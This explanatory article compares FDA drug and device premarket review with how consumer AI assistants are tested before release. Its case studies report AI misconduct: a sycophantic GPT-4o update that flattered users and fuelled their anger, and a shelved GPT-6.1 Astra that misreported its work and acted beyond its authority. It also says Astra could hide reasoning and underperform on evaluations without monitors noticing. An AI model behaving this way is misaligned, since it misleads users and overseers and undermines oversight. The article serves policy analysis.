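# Minimum testing before release for consumer AI assistants, compared with drug and device regulation

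## What premarket review is and why it has been proposed for AI assistants

Premarket review is the examination of evidence about a product before its maker may sell or release it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries it out for drugs and for the riskier medical devices. The maker runs tests, submits the results and waits for a decision. Developers of consumer AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, don't need this kind of approval from any American regulator. The developer decides what to test, for how long, and whether the results are good enough, both for a new assistant and for later changes to how an existing one answers.

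Since 2017, lawyers, researchers, AI executives and a White House official have proposed applying the FDA's method to AI. The usual slogan is "an FDA for AI". In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute calls that a blunt metaphor and prefers to consider where each of the agency's powers might apply.

### Tests joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the core of premarket review "approval regulation". A regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, usually sale, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who has written a history of the FDA.

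Several related kinds of rule have only some of the features of premarket review. A licence can restrict who enters a market without requiring product tests, since it may depend on qualifications, fees or security. A disclosure rule requires a firm to report what it found. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required firms to report certain test results but gave officials no corresponding power to refuse a release. In an audit, an outsider checks a firm against a standard, but a bad finding does not block a release unless another rule gives it that effect.

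Combining required tests with a veto changes how firms behave. The regulator probably sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it will need the same regulator's approval again and has reason to maintain a good reputation with it. Carpenter and Ezell add that the main cost of the system is the experiments, and that the agency's own decision is a smaller part. If that holds for AI assistants, the size and length of the required tests will affect the cost more than the speed of the paperwork will.

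### How drugs and devices reach the American market

Two disasters led to the US drug rules. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, recounts the first and the law that followed. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof of effectiveness.

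Review of a new drug now begins before any person takes it. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the company first submits its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information and trial plans. Reviewers then have 30 days to let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold". Holds are rare, and one reason for them is that volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. The trials themselves run in three phases.

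- Phase I gives the drug to 20 to 100 people over several months, to find out what dose the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. About 70% of drugs move on.
- Phase II takes in up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. It adds safety data and helps researchers design the larger trials. About 33% move on.
- Phase III takes in 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It tests whether the drug benefits them, and it is more likely to bring out rare or slow side effects. Between 25% and 30% move on.

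Multiplied together, those rates imply that only six or seven of every 100 drugs entering Phase I get past Phase III. Most drugs therefore drop out during testing, before the FDA has an application to approve or reject.

The company then applies for permission to sell. In its guide, the FDA asks for adequate data from two large controlled trials, which compare patients on the drug with patients who receive something else. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets targets for the agency's review times. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Those months are counted from the end of a 60-day filing period, so the full wait is about a year, or eight months for priority applications. Priority review is generally for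 drugs that offer a significant improvement in treating, diagnosing or preventing a serious condition. Accelerated approval is a separate programme, under which the FDA accepts earlier and less direct evidence of benefit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that actual review times largely match the targets (GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020)).

After approving a drug, the FDA can still require more studies, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market. Collecting and acting on evidence of harm once a product is in use is called postmarket surveillance.

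Medical devices follow several routes, depending on risk. The FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* describes three classes, with Class I generally posing the lowest risk and Class III the highest. Some simple products, such as many elastic bandages, need no submission. Other Class I and II devices need 510(k) clearance, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, which means the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. That often takes no new trial in patients.

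A Class III device, such as an implanted pacemaker, ordinarily needs premarket approval. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes this as the most stringent route, in which the maker must supply valid scientific evidence of reasonable safety and effectiveness for the device's intended use. A new kind of device with no predicate would automatically go into Class III, even if its risk were modest, but the De Novo process lets the FDA place it in Class I or II instead. Later products can then use it as their predicate. A rule for AI assistants could borrow from either full approval or the lighter comparison with a product already on sale.

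"Intended use" also determines whether an AI product is subject to this system. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, in part, as something intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The FDA infers intent largely from the seller's labels, advertising and other claims. An assistant offered for writing, coding and general questions is therefore not ordinarily a medical device, even though many people ask it about their symptoms or tell it about their depression. If the developer advertised a version for diagnosing skin cancer from photographs, that version would be a device, even if it used the same model.

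### What an assistant consists of

People speak of "the model", but a consumer assistant is a set of parts, and the developer can change most of them separately.

- The base model is a very large set of numbers, the product of training on text in bulk. By itself it continues a text; it has no settled manner of answering.
- Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model answers and what it refuses, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.
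- The system prompt is a block of written instructions that the developer puts in front of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can set the tone or say how to respond to someone in distress.
- Routing sends each question to one of several models, perhaps a cheap one for easy questions and a slower one for hard or sensitive ones.
- Memory carries details from earlier conversations into new ones, so two people may get different answers to the same question.
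- Filters are separate programs that check questions and answers and block some of them.

OpenAI chose how long to test GPT-4 and what standard the model should meet before release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the company had spent more than six months after training finished looking for harms and deciding on that standard (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

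Other changes take minutes. The assistant runs on the developer's servers, so when the developer edits a system prompt or swaps a model, every user's next message can go to the new version. Users do not have to install anything, and many will not know that anything has changed. A change to how a deployed assistant answers is a behaviour update, even if the assistant gains no new ability.

The AI Now Institute points out that a drug is a fixed object, while many AI systems change after release and need continuing attention. But the ability to change an assistant after release also makes a bad update easier to withdraw than a bad drug. In 1937 the FDA had to send out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the poisonous sulfanilamide, whereas an assistant's developer can return all users to the earlier version from one place, a step known as rollback. This weakens one argument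 for review before release, though rollback doesn't help people harmed before the developer notices the problem.

### From "An FDA for Algorithms" to the White House

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, set out an early and detailed version of the proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that machine-learning systems resemble complex drugs because even their makers struggle to predict how they will fail or to explain a failure afterwards. For example, when IBM's quiz-playing program Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, its engineers could suggest several explanations but could not confirm any of them.

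Tutt wanted a federal agency that could set standards, require disclosure and, for certain algorithms in certain uses, require premarket approval, which he counted among the most aggressive options. A self-driving car, for instance, might have to show with 95% statistical confidence that it would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles. He also drew on the history of drug law, in which Congress strengthened the FDA after each disaster, and argued that an agency for algorithms could be created before people died. His sample standards cover cars, share trading and the screening of job applicants. Defining an equivalent measure for a program that holds conversations is much harder than counting fatal crashes.

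The AI researcher Gary Marcus proposed premarket review in the Senate on 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. Asked what he would enact, he put first "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". He said somebody has to look at a product before a company introduces it to 100 million people. He wanted developers to make the case that the benefits outweigh the harms, qualified outsiders to examine that case, and a monitoring agency to have the power to recall products.

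At the same U.S. Senate hearing, Altman asked for a licensing agency, tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. Unlike Marcus, he wanted the tests to look for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control. He based the case for licensing on much more powerful future systems, not on what models could do at the time. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular high-risk uses and warned against letting a debate over a new agency slow down regulation of existing risks.

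The idea had opponents from the start. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, argued that licensing would lead to technological stagnation. Supporters, meanwhile, developed more elaborate proposals. The one in *Certified Safe* is modeled mainly on aircraft certification and would require developers to get permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and again before deploying it.

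On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, revived the comparison on Fox Business, saying the administration was studying a possible executive order under which future models that create vulnerabilities would be released to the public after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026)). He meant computer security vulnerabilities, and Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) names Anthropic's Mythos as the kind of model the White House wanted to vet. The industry and others in the White House objected, and the order President Trump signed in June was light-touch, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

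These four people were worried about different things: car crashes, models that escape control, and hacking. Marcus's proposal was the closest fit for consumer assistants, because he tied review to the number of people a product would reach. An assistant can do harm without any dangerous capability, for example by flattering its users or encouraging someone's delusion.

### What approval regulation needs in order to work

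Carpenter and Ezell describe conditions that drug regulation depends on but its admirers seldom mention. The product, a molecule, and the firm behind it are both identifiable. The risks are measurable. Researchers know to look for liver damage, for example, and they can test for it and estimate how likely it is. Testing is hard to hide because it involves hospitals, funders and professional bodies as well as the FDA. Limits are enforceable, partly because insurers and doctors stand between an unapproved drug and the patient.

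Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, meets these conditions less well. Further training or new software built around a model can change its risks, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product and whether evidence about one version applies to the next. The companies that train the models are mostly well known, but other companies may adapt and deploy them while knowing much less about how they work.

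Measuring the risks is a deeper problem. Nobody can assign a reliable probability to some of the feared events, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, tends to cover scenarios people have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in testing than in use.

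Regulators see little of what happens inside AI companies. By contrast, American government agencies employ more than 60,000 people to examine banks. A developer could also train a model without reporting it or move abroad, although training a large model is easier to detect because it needs so much computing power.

Carpenter and Ezell say the greatest obstacles are enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development and release and, perhaps more important, the poor match between AI evaluation and a method that relies on large samples and well-defined risks. They are far from calling approval regulation impossible. The drug system took most of a century to evolve, and they think regulators could learn some of what they would need to know from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements.

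Their subject, however, was catastrophic risk. The everyday behaviour of a consumer assistant is much easier to measure. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 will appear about 100 times in a million conversations, which is enough to estimate its rate and to compare an old version with a new one. It is harder to decide what counts as a fault. The harm, such as an illness that goes untreated after false reassurance, also tends to happen outside the conversation, where the developer cannot see it. Benefit, which the FDA weighs against risk, is harder still to measure. The AI Now Institute notes that there is no agreement on what effectiveness means for AI.

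Enforcement also looks more promising at release than during training, which a company can do in secret. An assistant offered to millions of people is hard to hide. The firm that sells it usually also runs it and can withdraw it, so a regulator would know whom to order to stop. Models that people download and run themselves are an exception.

Outsiders still can't easily observe the tests, because companies run them on their own computers without a hospital or ethics board present. A testing rule would have to give outsiders access.

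Of the conditions for premarket review, AI assistants least fit the need for an identifiable product. The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style review suits a finished application better than a base model, because an application has a more definite use to judge it by. A consumer assistant is a finished application, but people use it for almost anything, and the tested combination of model, prompt, routing and filters may change within weeks. The FDA can expect a molecule it approves to be the same one on sale years later, whereas a regulator of assistants would first have to decide which changes make a new product.

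## How companies test an assistant before release, and how a bad update got through

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the company tests ChatGPT before release. OpenAI published it after a harmful update passed its review.

### From a candidate model to a public release

Each major update to ChatGPT's model begins with new post-training. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the assistant's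 manner.

Staff often test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate that model for launch. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch in May 2024. In its account of May 2025, the company described these checks on a candidate:

- Offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts, without real users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be.
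- Expert testers, who are experienced model designers inside the company, spend a good deal of time talking with the candidate. They judge whether it seems helpful and respectful and whether it fits the Model Spec. Staff call these sessions "vibe checks", and the aim is to catch problems that the scores miss.
- Safety evaluations mostly measure whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. They also cover its answers to high-stakes questions, for example about suicide or health.
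- Frontier-risk evaluations apply only to models that may be among the most capable. They measure whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
- Red teaming also applies only to frontier models and to risky new features. Both employees and outsiders take part.
- A/B tests come after the safety checks. A small number of users get the new version, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they use the product.

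OpenAI gave no duration for any of these steps. It described only the safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a bad result alone would stop the release. The company also measured deception and hallucination (a model's invention of false facts), but used the results more to track progress than to hold back a launch. The people deciding whether to release could weigh offline scores, expert opinion and A/B results as they liked.

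The last step is to widen access, which a company can do by adding users gradually or by releasing most of a product and holding back the riskiest part. OpenAI did the latter with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features.

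By then OpenAI had added earlier checks. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want, including whether it stays within the limits they set. The company also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a simulation is closer to real use than a fixed set of prompts, and it doesn't expose customers to the model.

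Other results from Astra make testing look less dependable. Developers often read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of bad intent. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this text than its predecessor and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. These were adversarial tests, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. But unlike drugs, some models can behave differently because they are being tested, and a rule for assistants would have to allow for that. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of being evaluated, along with the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

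### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared a candidate update that combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company had good reason to try this, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree more.

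OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The memory feature also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

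The candidate's offline scores generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the expert testers were not explicitly testing for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release evaluations did not include a test for sycophancy either. The company's researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

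The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would therefore score well. Testing it on more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but would not have shown whether the answers were good for them.

A few experts had misgivings about the update, but the company released it because the numbers were favourable. It said afterwards that "this was the wrong call".

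OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started to return all users to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. At least some people used the update for about five days.

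OpenAI said that during that time the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour could affect mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that OpenAI issued first. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many people were harmed. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance.

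The speed of the rollback supports the argument for relying on monitoring after release rather than review before it. Staff noticed the problem within three days of the first exposure. But this fault showed up in ordinary conversations, and users complained about it. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice in a reassuring tone might have drawn few complaints.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

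OpenAI promised several changes to its process.

- It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it had only proxy measures or expert opinion to go on and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its offline and A/B tests more generally.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
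- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most for anyone drafting a rule. It would have reversed OpenAI's April 2025 decision if the company had taken the testers' misgivings seriously enough. But OpenAI did not say how strong an expert's objection had to be, or who would decide when the experts' judgment conflicted with the numbers.

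OpenAI later began to measure sycophancy. The system card for GPT-5, the safety report that accompanied the model in August 2025, gave a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early measurements from real use, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. A regulator would still want to know what score would have stopped GPT-5's release, because without a pass mark fixed in advance, the company can take the score into account but still decide for itself whether to release the model.

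OpenAI has also published more about its smaller releases. In 2025 it wrote system cards for "big new launches". In October 2026 its *Safety* news page listed a safety publication for an update to two existing models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum to the Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI named seven points as the most important things to know about the safety of GPT-6 Astra itself. They cover cyberattacks, resistance to manipulation by users, unauthorised actions, monitoring and high-risk conversations, including those with users under 18, but not flattery.

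### Which risks can stop a release

The largest developers also have safety frameworks, which are written policies that list certain severe risks and set out what the company must do when a model reaches a given level of danger. OpenAI's main one is the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

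OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under the framework, OpenAI makes the final decision, because no regulator then makes its own as the FDA does for a drug.

The same version of the framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause and to another change that made previously mandatory testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary. The clause illustrates a weakness of any voluntary release rule. A company that holds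 back a product alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so it has reason to allow itself exceptions, whereas a legal rule would apply to its rivals too.

On 28 May 2026 the company added a second document, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers four kinds of risk:

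- cyberattacks on a large scale
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and interference in elections
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

If the remaining risk in these areas is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. It sets a high threshold for severe harm, such as a material contribution to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A sycophantic assistant could slightly harm a great many people without ever causing such an incident.

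OpenAI defines harmful manipulation, the risk that sounds closest to the fault in GPT-4o, as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are organised campaigns, so flattering one lonely user would be unlikely to qualify. The company also calls its approach to this risk exploratory, has set no levels of danger for it, and believes that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

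The rules for updates are looser still. OpenAI says that it "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that the risks have changed. Every six months it decides whether its most capable models need a new safety report, and it can skip the report if their capabilities have not materially changed. The April 2025 update changed GPT-4o's personality but gave it no dangerous new ability, so these rules would not clearly have required a full review.

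Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, has concentrated on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and models that might resist control. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic also tests for sycophancy and has reported results in its system cards since 2025. As at OpenAI, the company measures everyday behaviour and can act on it, but its formal thresholds concern catastrophes.

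These thresholds affect releases. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would expand its testing and slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework required this because OpenAI could not show that Astra was below the Critical level, even though it had not shown that Astra had reached it. The burden of proof for a new drug works the same way.

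Companies can still disagree about when to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some work, days after Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. No outside body had set a standard that both had to meet.

### How long the testing takes

Public evidence on how long companies test their assistants is patchy, and most of it concerns the launch of new models. Altman said OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it in March 2023. On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that employees and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.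 OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to get ahead of a Google announcement, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death.

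On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability. It released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. Testing took longer than that overall, because OpenAI had already run preliminary evaluations by 7 August, but the company also spent part of the 27 days building safeguards. The FDA's check before a drug's first human trial can alone take slightly longer than 27 days.

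OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff used the time to secure its research systems, test their defences and extend monitoring. When OpenAI published this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. A developer under strong competitive pressure can evidently stop for weeks when it believes the danger is serious enough.

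Releases usually come much faster. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about three weeks later, and was already preparing another for October. If a rule required several months of testing for each new model, OpenAI would have to release far fewer models or test several at once.

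OpenAI's testing period for the sycophantic GPT-4o update is unknown, as is the length of its A/B test. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to set a minimum testing period, because they cannot tell from the best-documented failure of a behaviour update whether a few more weeks of testing would have helped.

### The model that OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported the decision in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* and called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The company had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex within days or weeks. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

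Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Jain as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting on its work.

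OpenAI had made the opposite decision in April 2025, when it let good scores and contented users outweigh the doubts of a few testers. In 2026, it gave up a nearly finished product because of poor results on alignment tests, despite clear gains in ability. One likely reason for the change is that by 2026 the company had tests for these faults, so the people who wanted to stop the release could point to measurements. Another is that a summer of widely reported incidents, in which AI agents got into systems they had no permission to enter, had made this kind of fault look more damaging.

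The case is good evidence that a company's own testing can stop a release, and that a model's behaviour can be the reason, as well as dangerous knowledge. It is weaker evidence that such testing would catch flattery. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra appeared when the model acted on a user's behalf, where a false report or an unauthorised action is fairly easy to recognise. Testers looking for sycophancy have to decide when encouragement becomes excessive, and users may like the excess. Jain's public explanation included no scores or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether a slightly better one would have been released.

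Outsiders have since gained some access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They are to work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This provides some of the access a regulator would need, but OpenAI set up the arrangement voluntarily.

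OpenAI has also called for a stricter requirement at an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The proposal covers the training of the most capable models, so a small update to an assistant's personality, like the one that went wrong in 2025, could still fall outside it.

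## What governments ask for before release, and who can stop one

In early December 2026, a general-purpose assistant still needed no official approval in the United States, but the federal government had already influenced releases. That summer, Anthropic took two models offline because of federal export controls, and OpenAI delayed one of its own after a reported request from the White House.

### The order of 2 June 2026

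President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing new models. The classified tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

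A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose these partners together, and the partners' early access is meant partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials may therefore see a model well before the public does.

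The order gives officials no power to refuse a release. One clause rules out reading this part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause applies only to that part, so officials kept the powers they had under other laws, including export controls.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days instead of 30, the only substantive difference according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Trump planned to sign that draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) quotes his worry that the draft "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. It also cites press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to him in the hours before he called it off. The cut is therefore poor evidence of how long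 such tests need to last.

The government was already testing some models under voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, looks for national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to Görgen, it has nominally carried out 40 evaluations before deployment. Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to keep a meaningful role under the order, but noted that secret thresholds would let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public. The firm also asked whether officials would use early access to extract concessions from developers.

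### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. At first, the company gave it only to a small group of critical infrastructure companies, which used it to find and fix faults in their systems. When Anthropic decided to widen access to Mythos and another model, Fable, the government responded with export controls.

Such controls usually keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, but these also barred foreign nationals living in the United States from using the models. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the ban was so complex to enforce that it had to shut the models down. The government was reacting to another company's claims that users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with officials and received assurances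 that it was safe.

Fable was available to the public again by mid-July, after weeks offline and private talks between Anthropic and the White House. Anthropic had added safeguards that limited Fable's abilities and handed requests to weaker models more often. These safeguards were meant to prevent hacking, but through the routing described earlier they also changed the assistant that ordinary customers used. The June order provides for testing a model's cyber abilities, but not for checking whether such safeguards make its everyday answers worse.

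OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 after the White House reportedly asked it to. Such a request is not a legal order, but OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse after watching a competitor lose two products for weeks.

### The charge of disguised licensing

Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes premarket approval of AI. He calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than an open one, because developers do not know what would make a model too dangerous to release or safe enough to return. By his account, the government acted against Fable on verbal evidence, without producing a report of an expert evaluation, and Anthropic had no formal route of appeal and so had to negotiate privately. The FDA, which he also thinks is deeply flawed, at least has to decide on technical grounds under a procedure Congress established.

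Londoño criticizes the policy and takes much of his account from Anthropic's side. He also goes beyond his evidence when he infers that companies that decline the voluntary tests are likely to face retaliation, since Anthropic said it had taken part in testing before the controls arrived. If that is right, the episode is better evidence that cooperation gives a developer little protection. That would be an equally serious fault in a voluntary scheme, because the main thing it can offer a company is some assurance about what happens next.

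The administration describes its policy as a partnership that developers join by choice. In the order, Trump criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work closely with industry, but he accepts that advanced models raise national security problems that agencies must handle together. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep America's lead.

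It is also reasonable to keep some tests secret. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a developer could train its model to pass. But neither is a reason to deny a company an appeal. American courts already hear some cases that involve classified evidence, and an agency can give the company its reasons in confidence.

Under an informal system, political influence could stop a safe model or let through a dangerous one. Critics disagree about who is likely to misuse such a system. Londoño fears that officials will punish companies they dislike. He says the FDA has sometimes ordered extra drug reviews for political reasons. Görgen is more concerned that intelligence agencies will test in secret and that well-connected executives will weaken the rules. He points out that the FDA takes public comment on its rules and publishes its evaluations, and that companies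 can challenge its decisions in court.

The danger is greater for a rule on everyday conduct. Testing whether a model can break into a bank's systems gives a fairly neutral result, but testing whether an assistant is balanced, respectful or too agreeable requires judging speech. The administration had recently made it a priority to keep what it called "woke" AI out of federal agencies. A regulator with broad power to review an assistant's manner could use it to influence the assistant's politics. Narrow tests, such as whether the assistant endorses a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, would give the regulator less opportunity to do this.

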